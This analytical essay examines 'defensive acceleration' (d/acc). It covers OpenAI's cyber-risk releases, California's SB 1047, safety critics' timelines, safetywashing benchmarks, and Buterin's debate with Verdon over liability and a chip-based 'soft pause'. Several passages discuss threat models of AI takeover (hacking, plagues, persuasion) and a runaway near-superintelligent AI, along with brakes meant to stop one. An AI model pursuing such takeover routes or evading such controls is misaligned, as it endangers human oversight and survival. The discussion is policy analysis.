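Nobody owns the term d/acc, so a company can use it while keeping only those of the four d's that suit it. Arms manufacturers also call their business "defense." Nielsen wrote in 2023 that visions of technology need good labels to survive, and that good labels tend to attract tribes. A label is captured when the people who ignore its conditions become more visible than those who keep them. Someone who openly works on offense under the name d/acc is easy to spot, but a company that talks about defense while keeping control of the technology for itself is harder to judge.

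OpenAI is a well-documented case. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's models would soon reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* explains that a model at this level removes obstacles to attacks, for example by automating break-ins at reasonably well-protected targets. According to the framework, this could upset the balance between offense and defense. Altman planned to restrict what people could do with the models at first, then shift over time toward helping them fix flaws. CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent Cybersecurity High threshold* (2026) quotes him as calling this help "defensive acceleration" and "the primary mitigation".

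This comes close to what critics would fear. OpenAI was about to release a product that it expected to help attackers, and its main answer to that risk was that the product would help defenders too. Altman added that the world should adopt such tools quickly, because many other very capable models would soon exist. That may well be true, but a company with a product to sell would be expected to argue it anyway.

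OpenAI used the phrase again two weeks later for its trusted access program, which checks users' identities before giving them models with fewer restrictions for security work. The announcement doesn't mention Buterin, and the company may have arrived at the phrase independently. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) recommended "controlled acceleration". OpenAI opposed limiting powerful models to a very small number of partners, arguing that attackers would not wait. It preferred tiered access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more dangerous capabilities. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities, which couldn't run such models themselves, would get help through security companies and government programs.

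By June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* was arguing, in language much like Buterin's, that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) made a similar case for using AI against biological threats.

These documents support half of the charge. In them, OpenAI used defensive acceleration to justify releasing models that it considered risky, but not to argue against AI laws, and in the April plan it asked for closer coordination with the government. The documents all come from one company, so they can't show how often investors, arms makers or lobbyists use the phrase. Campaigners who tried in 2025 to get Congress to block state AI laws relied mainly on other arguments, such as competition with China and the cost of complying with many different sets of rules.

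Buterin dislikes the kind of access OpenAI chose. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that in October 2026 he supported the decision by Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, to leave advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He thinks limiting what a model can do is much less harmful than limiting who may use it. He fears a society that demands identification for every kind of interaction with AI and ranks people's access by their credentials and nationality.

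OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* notes that defensive and offensive work have much in common, which suggests that Moonshot's approach has a drawback for defenders. In a British and American government evaluation cited by iProUP, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of offensive skill, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. People who rely on Kimi are probably also less able to find the flaws in their own software. Buterin and OpenAI therefore disagree about a real tradeoff, and Buterin's ideas would be an inconvenient choice for a company that only wanted cover.

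### A bill in California

A supporter of regulation can still supply arguments to its opponents. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. As Buterin describes it in *d/acc*, the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Developers would have had to take certain safety-testing measures before releasing these models, and would have been liable if they weren't careful enough. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, and many opponents called it a threat to open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

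Buterin disagreed with the complaint about open source. The bill's cost thresholds were so high that it affected only the most powerful models, and even Llama 3, which Meta let anyone download, was probably exempt. Openness is one of d/acc's main values, so anyone using d/acc as cover for deregulation would have had an easy reason to oppose the bill.

But he did think the bill was overfitted to the present, meaning it depended too much on facts about AI that were already changing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but even several times as much would have been far below the bill's threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training to inference, the computation a model does when it answers a question.

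Newsom had given a similar reason for his veto. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Buterin published his criticism three months later, so it can't have influenced the decision. The complaint that a law aims at the wrong target is a reason to write a better one, but it serves people who want no law equally well, because they get what they want if the better one never passes. In this case, California did pass a more modest law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

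Buterin wrote that his doubts about the bill were no excuse for doing nothing. He preferred to start with legal liability, and thought that placing it on users would create the best incentives because they decide what the AI does. AI companies would welcome that approach, but he accepted that many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also considered it reasonable to hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, since they have the money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

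### Three years, and then three more

The criticism of his first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics agreed that d/acc would be a good plan if strong AI were half a century away. But they argued that if AI matched people at most intellectual work in three years and far surpassed them three years after that, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. That would mean passing strong regulations that may upset powerful people.

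Those dates are about 2028 and 2031, counting from January 2025, when Buterin described this critique. Many defenses take longer than that to install. The British and American governments already have new encryption standards, but they plan to finish replacing vulnerable encryption in 2035. Millions of buildings need air filters, and most landlords worldwide have not started installing them.

If the critics are right about the timing, d/acc could make things worse even if no one abuses it. An engineer might join a company that makes air testers instead of campaigning for limits on AI, or a legislator might vote against those limits because better defenses are on the way. The defenses could be real and still arrive too late. Buterin largely accepted this point, which is why he proposed the soft pause.

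In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the defenses would be good enough even if they arrived. Both work at MIRI, the institute Soares heads. Citing Buterin's first essay, they discuss defensive acceleration as a way to make a "Light-Touch" world safe, where governments mostly leave AI companies alone. They expect powerful AI to reach many people in that world, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation don't deter an attacker who is willing to die, so defenders would have to be able to stop every kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher call "a very strong requirement". They expect biological weapons to be much easier to make than to defend against, and they expect AI to speed up work on new weapons while defenders try to catch up.

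They add that stopping terrorists would not be enough, because the strategy also depends on its being fairly easy to give AI systems goals compatible with human survival. They think this could be very difficult.

Buterin himself lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. If defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of blocking each, they would block all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). With ten routes, they would block them all about 35 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about a strategy that has to block every route.

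The multiplication makes sense for extinction, which a single failure could cause. It undervalues defenses against smaller disasters, since a filter that prevents half of the infections in an outbreak saves many lives even if the outbreak continues. Barnett and Scher agree that defensive acceleration could avoid some risks.

Their version of d/acc also differs from Buterin's. They imagine American companies or agencies using defensive technology to keep adversaries from doing harm, while Buterin distrusts plans that depend on one country being the good side. They also assume light regulation, although Buterin had proposed liability and the soft pause four months earlier. They suggest that stricter controls on supply chains would make the strategy more viable, though these would need much more government. In a separate list of research questions, they mention monitoring orders for synthetic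 DNA, which someone who shares Buterin's later views could accept.

Barnett and Scher prefer that countries build an "off switch" for AI and eventually halt its development. They rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as low under this plan and high in the light-touch world. The ratings are their own judgments, and the low ones hold only if countries agree on a halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult.

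### Does defense need the best models?

D/acc would speed up the AI race most directly if its defenses needed frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Air filters and germicidal lamps don't need them, but computer security may, because attackers will eventually have strong models too and defenders want to find the flaws first. OpenAI made this argument in April, when it described America's lead as temporary and urged defenders to use it. But each time a new model can find more flaws, defenders have only a limited time before attackers have one as good.

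Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws, programmers repair 500 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after six months. At that point, 7,000 flaws are still open. If a better model could find 15,000 and attackers again caught up in six months, 12,000 would still be open. Doubling either the rate of repair or the time before attackers caught up would cut the original 7,000 to 4,000. The better model would leave defenders safer only if it also helped them repair more than about 1,333 flaws a month. It might, since AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, but people still have to check and install them.

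The slow repairs in Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggest that fixing flaws is the bottleneck. OpenAI acknowledged in *Daybreak* that reports of vulnerabilities "on their own, do not protect anyone". Business customers fixed many flaws with a weaker public model. If repair is the bottleneck, much useful defensive work can be done with models that are already public, and defense gives companies little reason to hurry out the next one.

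Buterin's hopes for security depend on very capable AI. In September 2026 he rejected the claim that AI hacking would doom cybersecurity, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He argued that an AI able to prove famous theorems could also prove mathematically that a program is secure. Someone would still have to define "secure", and he warned that a definition could exceed a thousand lines and still miss something important.

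One advantage of proofs over bug hunting is that a simple program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A company could therefore publish the proof and keep the model private. The proof also remains valid when attackers get better models, though they may find an attack that its definition of security left out. A d/acc supporter therefore has a reason to want frontier models to exist, but less reason to want everyone to have them at once.

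OpenAI's experience shows how quickly the danger can grow. In August 2026, less than seven months after Altman's announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level in the framework. An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also raised concern. Under the framework, which The Decoder quoted in January, OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. This rule constrains OpenAI, but the company writes the standards itself.

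None of this shows that d/acc sped up AI development. Buterin's science funds spent most of their money on biology, and they are tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centers each year. If d/acc makes AI advance faster, it probably does so by changing what engineers and legislators consider acceptable, and nobody has measured that effect.

### What safetywashing research measured

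"Safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting something as progress in safety when it isn't. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues studied how easily this could happen with the tests used to measure AI safety. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a capability score for each model. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

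Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests closely follow general capability, including some tests meant to measure truthfulness and moral knowledge. Other tests didn't show this pattern. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a safer model should know less. When a safety test does follow capability, a company can train a bigger model for ordinary commercial reasons and then advertise the better score as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues recommended tests that measure something other than general capability.

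The study measured the opportunity for safetywashing, but not how often companies take it. An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that answers more truthfully because it knows more is still more truthful. But a high correlation means that the company needed no special safety work to achieve the improvement.

General improvements in AI can be presented as gains for defense. CISO Marketplace's account of what an OpenAI coding model "already delivers for security teams" includes its score of 56.4 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 50.8 percent for an earlier model. SWE-Bench Pro tests how well a model can fix problems in large, unfamiliar programs. That skill helps security teams, but it also helps anyone else who writes software, including malware. The number of flaws a model finds has a similar limitation, because it will rise with almost any improvement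 in the model. The share of those flaws that people have repaired is a better measure of whether anyone is safer.

### Telling cover from strategy

Supporters of d/acc can reply that imitators don't discredit a good idea. Oil companies use wind farms in their advertising, but the wind farms still produce electricity. Supporters can also argue that an AI developer who hears only "stop" from one side may turn to e/acc, so d/acc could be slowing dangerous AI by giving such developers something better to build. This is plausible, but showing that it has happened would require evidence about where d/acc's engineers came from and what they would have done otherwise.

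To judge a particular company, it would help to see what it does when defense takes time or money. A company that really relies on defenders to make its releases safe should sometimes hold a model back until they are ready. It should pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, including fixes that don't use its products. OpenAI's February commitment of $10 million consisted of credits for its own models, which are useful to security teams but also bring in users. A company that relies on defenders should also accept some rules that it can't rewrite later.

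*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that AI developers could change their charters or give a fraction of their assets to a body focused on safety. The post concedes that defensive acceleration would be hard to define in advance. This is a serious weakness, because a company that can decide afterwards what counted as defense can never be shown to have broken its promise.

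Buterin does fairly well by these standards. He rejected a popular argument against SB 1047, and he defended a slowdown in data centers when, by Frances' count, seven of the largest AI-related cryptocurrencies had lost an average of 29.7 percent in a month. But he has no AI model to delay, so he has less to lose by taking these positions than Altman would.

OpenAI's record is mixed. Its restrictions inconvenience paying customers, and it has publicly discussed pacing its development, but its defensive programs have also given it reasons to give more people access to stronger models. Outsiders could judge such companies better if the companies published, with each new model, how many of the serious flaws found by the previous model were still unfixed.

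## Does it concede too much to AI safety?

Accelerationists make the opposite complaint, that d/acc gives in to people who fear AI. They can point out that Buterin, who distrusts central power, has proposed a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI. Their best-known spokesman is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware. He started e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and Forbes identified him in December 2023.

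Verdon has debated d/acc with Buterin, but he wrote e/acc's founding texts before d/acc existed, and his targets were effective altruists and regulators. Most accelerationist objections to d/acc are therefore arguments against AI safety in general, and they apply to d/acc only where Buterin agrees with AI safety advocates.

### Growth as a law of nature

In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that e/acc began among friends who mocked effective altruists and others "that seek to control our lives". The theory behind the mockery starts with physics, as set out in 2022 by Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It borrows from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself so as to absorb and release more of it. The underlying formula compares a process with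 the same process run backwards. If the process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, then

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Verdon concludes that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more energy, and that life, intelligence and civilization are all results of this. He describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism is then a kind of intelligence, because it keeps moving resources to whichever organizations prove useful.

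His case for competition rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. Suppose two industries of equal size grow at 10 and 30 percent a year. In the simplest version of the theorem, their average growth rate of 20 percent rises by about one percentage point a year, as the faster industry becomes a larger part of the whole. If a regulator halves the gap by pushing them to 15 and 25 percent, the average rises by only a quarter of a point. Because less variation means slower improvement, e/acc supporters want as much variety as possible in products, companies and even governments.

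Verdon also thinks central steering fails for practical reasons. He argues that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and receive information that gets worse as it moves up the hierarchy. Anyone who corrupts the top also controls everything below. He gave his fullest spoken account in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. There he compared a healthy society to a quantum computer, which spreads each piece of information over many parts so that no single fault can destroy the information.

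The physics supports much less than Verdon claims. The formula implies that a process that releases a lot of heat is hard to undo, but it doesn't rank possible futures. A city and the fire that burns it down both release heat, and the fire does it faster. A reader commenting on Verdon's notes objected to following the "will of the universe" by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish younger life. Fisher's theorem has a similar gap, since "fitness" here only means growth, and a successful ransomware gang also grows. The argument about the limits of regulators' knowledge is better and doesn't depend on the physics.

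Verdon and Buterin also value different things. According to the notes, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon counts himself among its post-humanists, who expect intelligence to leave biology behind as it spreads to the stars. Buterin ends *d/acc* by calling humans "the brightest star". Both hope people will merge with AI to some degree, but someone who could accept machines as our successors has less reason to make sacrifices for a way to slow AI down.

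### Common ground

The two men met on March 25, 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a 98-minute podcast episode from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Andreessen's firm. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. The group spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that people run locally, and about eight on whether AI should slow down.

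Verdon and Buterin had both long favored open source, and they share some fears. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks is a few companies and a government controlling AI together, and he wants a "separation of AI and state". He cited the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman as a warning about how much damage a few people at the top of an organization can do. Buterin had already made nearly the same point about that event.

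Verdon wants to keep competitors similarly capable so that none can dominate. Buterin agrees that this may prevent a dictatorship, but thinks it leaves everyone vulnerable if attacking is easy.

### Liability, which Verdon already accepted

In 2025, under pressure from safety researchers who expected powerful AI within a few years, Buterin proposed two ways to slow dangerous AI. The first was legal liability. He considered whether to hold liable for harm the people who use an AI, the companies that deploy it as a service, or the developers who build it.

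He prefers to place liability on users first. He thinks liable users will want AIs that closely follow their intentions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and will avoid ones that act on their own. He also thinks liability near the point of use gives companies less reason to keep models closed or demand customers' identities. For everyone else, he suggests a kind of tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but those who keep control would have to use some of it, say 20 percent, for public purposes. A developer who publishes a model and gives up control of it would presumably owe less than one who sells access.

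Verdon had accepted much of this a year earlier. He said whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and expected customers to avoid unreliable products as a result. He opposed requiring companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but thought independent auditors would appear because buyers would want them. So by the standards of e/acc's own founder, making deployers liable concedes nothing to AI safety, though making developers liable might if it deterred hobbyists from publishing their work.

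Neither man's version of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $100 million, so it has about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. In 2023 Robin Hanson, an economist who later appeared with Buterin in Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), suggested a partial remedy in which courts would multiply the damages for smaller accidents that show signs of an AI running out of control. A company would then pay heavily for a near miss while it still could. Neither approach covers armies, as Buterin admits, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

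### Can anyone pick the defenses in advance?

An accelerationist can object that d/acc depends on predictions no one can make. Verdon argues that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every year, an uncertainty of 1 percent exceeds 100 percent within seven years. He adds that anyone who could forecast the distant future would be rich from trading stocks. On this view, a donor can only guess which inventions will be defensive and which offensive.

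Chaos rules out detailed forecasts more than general ones. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Verdon relies on this distinction himself when he says the laws of physics make a grander future likely. Buterin's forecast that air filters will tend to do more good than harm is also general, so chaos is no stronger an objection to it than to Verdon's forecast that civilization will tend to grow.

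The harm from a wrong guess also depends on how someone acts on it. A donor who backs a useless filter wastes the grant. Money for neglected ideas even adds to the variety that e/acc values under Fisher's theorem. Verdon separately objects to charity because he thinks nonprofits distort the market and stop working when their money runs out, so people should build profitable companies instead. Buterin replies in *d/acc* that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", so open vaccines and similar projects may need donors.

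The objection is much stronger against regulation that depends on technical details. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Verdon criticized in the interview, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Three years after the order, a threshold meant for the most powerful models would have missed some of them. Buterin had made the same complaint about California's SB 1047, so he and the accelerationists agree on this point.

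### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen objects that slowing AI will cause deaths. Verdon extends the objection to people who don't exist yet. He argues that a larger civilization could support many more people, and he thinks we owe it to them to make that future happen.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI were about to prevent a tenth of those deaths when a pause began, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the pause would have to lower that chance by 0.75 points. An accelerationist therefore has to believe that a year of preparation would reduce the danger by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable for someone who already thinks the danger is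 tiny. But Verdon refuses to estimate the danger because he thinks there are too many possible futures, so he can't show that a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

Verdon's position is harder to defend if future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who counts them, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the galaxy by more than ten million years. This is because the delay would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Verdon could avoid this conclusion by counting an AI civilization that replaced us as a continuation of ours, but most people who worry about extinction would regard that replacement as the disaster they want to prevent.

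Buterin shares some of the accelerationists' concern about delay, but he thinks slowing AI would barely slow science. According to Frances, Buterin added in November 2026 that a slowdown in data centers, even if mistaken, would be no worse than ten or more other political mistakes.

### How much time would a soft pause buy?

Buterin's second concession was the soft pause, in case liability proved too weak. Governments would build the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, but would use it only if a near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophe.

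Better algorithms would wear away such a cut. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency, or how much developers get out of a given amount of computation, grows about sixfold a year. The time it takes to offset a cut by a factor of *C* is then

*t* = ln *C* / ln 6

which gives about 1.3 years for a tenfold cut and 2.6 years for a hundredfold one. This assumes that research continues at full speed, which it probably wouldn't, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In the table, "effective compute" means computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with 1 as its level just before the pause. The last two rows assume that the pause halves the rate of exponential growth, so that efficiency rises about 2.4-fold a year.

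| Cut in computing power | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to offset the cut | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6× | 1.3 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 6× | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 2.4× | 2.6 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 2.4× | 5.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In the first row, developers end a two-year pause with more than three times the effective compute they had when it began. With a 99 percent cut, effective compute stays below its starting level for the full two years at either rate.

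Kaplan's account partly supports both assumptions. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do, which suggests that the effect of a cut in computing power would wear off quickly. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a deep cut would slow algorithmic progress too. Nobody has tried a 90 percent cut, so any estimate of that slowdown is a guess.

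Buterin's two arguments about computing power are in some tension. In November he argued that limits on data centers have little downside because algorithms will soon make up the difference. Suppose two years of construction would have quadrupled the available computing power. Algorithms improving sixfold a year would make up for that in about nine months. The limits would then have little downside, as he says, but they would also give only about nine months to prepare.

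The soft pause looks better as an emergency measure. At Ho and colleagues' rate, algorithms gain only about 16 percent in a month, so a tenfold cut would keep nearly all its effect for the first few weeks. Buterin had this use in mind when he wrote that such a cut could decide whether humans win a "fast-paced battle" with a runaway AI. But his chips would need a new signature only once a week, so they could keep running for up to seven days after someone raised the alarm, which is too slow for an emergency that moves that fast. Daily signatures would shorten the delay but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

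The brake would also take years to install, because chips already in use don't check for signatures. If the world's stock of industrial AI chips doubled every year and every new chip checked for signatures, the old chips would still make up more than a tenth of the stock for over three years. Until then, a 90 percent cut would be impossible unless the owners of the old chips agreed to switch them off.

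Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. The Covid vaccines, one test of that claim, arrived about four times as fast as any earlier vaccine. A fourfold speedup would still make a pause worthwhile if the defenses were nearly ready, but it wouldn't be enough to refit the world's buildings.

### Who could refuse to sign?

Verdon warned that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He also argued that the demand for safety never ends, because a system that is 99.99 percent safe could always be a little safer, and each improvement justifies more surveillance. The soft pause seems to confirm his warning about centralization, since it would give three international bodies a power over AI that no institution has today.

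Buterin designed the scheme to limit how the signing bodies could use their power to shut down AI chips. It would exclude consumer devices. A signature would work on every chip covered or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's AI while sparing their own, and a government couldn't easily exempt its army. This makes the power much less useful to a would-be dictator, who would want to stop only his enemies. Buterin contrasts this equal treatment with export controls, which depend on trusting one side, and with the proposal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits.

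The signature requirement could still be used for blackmail. All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by not signing. A body whose members had little AI of their own would lose less from a stoppage than the others and could demand something for its signature. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body had one chance in a thousand of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of an unintended worldwide shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to about 0.02 percent, but two bodies would then have to agree to shut AI down deliberately.

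The equal treatment also causes trouble when a pause ends. Since nobody could authorize some chips without the rest, all of them would restart together, and developers would suddenly have ten to a hundred times as much computing power and a year or two of algorithmic improvements. A version of the lock that let every chip run at part speed would allow a gradual restart without favoring anyone.

Buterin's own forecast is the best support for Verdon's fear that control would keep expanding. Buterin expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". Once laptops can run dangerous AI, a pause that exempts them will no longer work, and frightened governments would want to include them. Buterin hopes that the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create strong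 pressure against including laptops. But phones already connect to their makers' servers all the time, and few owners notice. His better answer is that defenses should be ready by then, making the pause unnecessary. If they are late, he will have to choose between giving up the pause and accepting the kind of control he proposed d/acc to avoid.

Buterin's polls give him limited support against Verdon. His followers preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly every time he asked, but the polls left out the future Verdon wants, in which AI arrives quickly and nobody has a monopoly. The results are evidence against letting one trusted laboratory go first, which Verdon doesn't favor.

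### Does competition keep power spread out?

Instead of a brake, Verdon proposes more competitors. In 2023 he listed Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral as OpenAI's new rivals, and said the beauty of capitalism is that "you don't have to trust any one party too much". Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have since joined them, releasing models that anyone can download. On that evidence, competition has so far done more than any designed institution to keep AI out of a single owner's hands.

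The theorem behind e/acc gives a reason to doubt that this will last, because selection uses up the variety it depends on. If two industries start out equal and one grows 30 percent a year while the other grows 10 percent, the faster one will make up about 97 percent of their combined total after 20 years. Newcomers can restore the variety if they can still afford to enter.

Buterin made a related argument to 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader's relative advantage stays the same. If growth speeds up as AI improves, the leader pulls away. For example, if one of two laboratories starts 10 percent ahead and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its current size (d*x*/d*t* = *x*²), the leader will be eleven times as large as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. Buterin thinks the worst case is a single breakthrough that lets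 its discoverer find all the others first.

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't expect a "hyperbolic singularity", only "one big exponential", because learning about the physical world takes experiments, energy and time. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether growth will be exponential or hyperbolic. If he is right, rivals can keep up and a designed brake is less necessary. If growth turns hyperbolic even briefly, competition could end before anyone has time to respond.

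He also worries less than Buterin about who wins. He called billionaires' wealth a kind of "proof of stake voting", a term from blockchains, and trusts billionaires more than politicians to allocate money because they have a record of doing it well. Ethereum also relies on staking, but Buterin has spent years trying to keep the largest holders from deciding everything else. When wealth determines who gets a vote, most people can be left with no say even if there are many companies.

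Competition also does nothing to restrain attackers who don't care about their reputation. Verdon expects the market to favor caution, since customers won't pay for AI that harms them. But customers who want to attack others will pay for AI that helps them do it. When Fridman raised the problem of bad-faith actors, Verdon answered that free speech and free information would help people find the technologies that benefit everyone. They might, but they would also help attackers find harmful technologies.

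Suppose each of 10,000 groups has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent a year, or 63 percent over a decade. Adding competing groups makes tyranny less likely but raises this risk. Buterin expects people who live with such a risk to accept almost any protector, so a world of many equal rivals may not last. If better defenses made each group ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 percent with the same number of groups.
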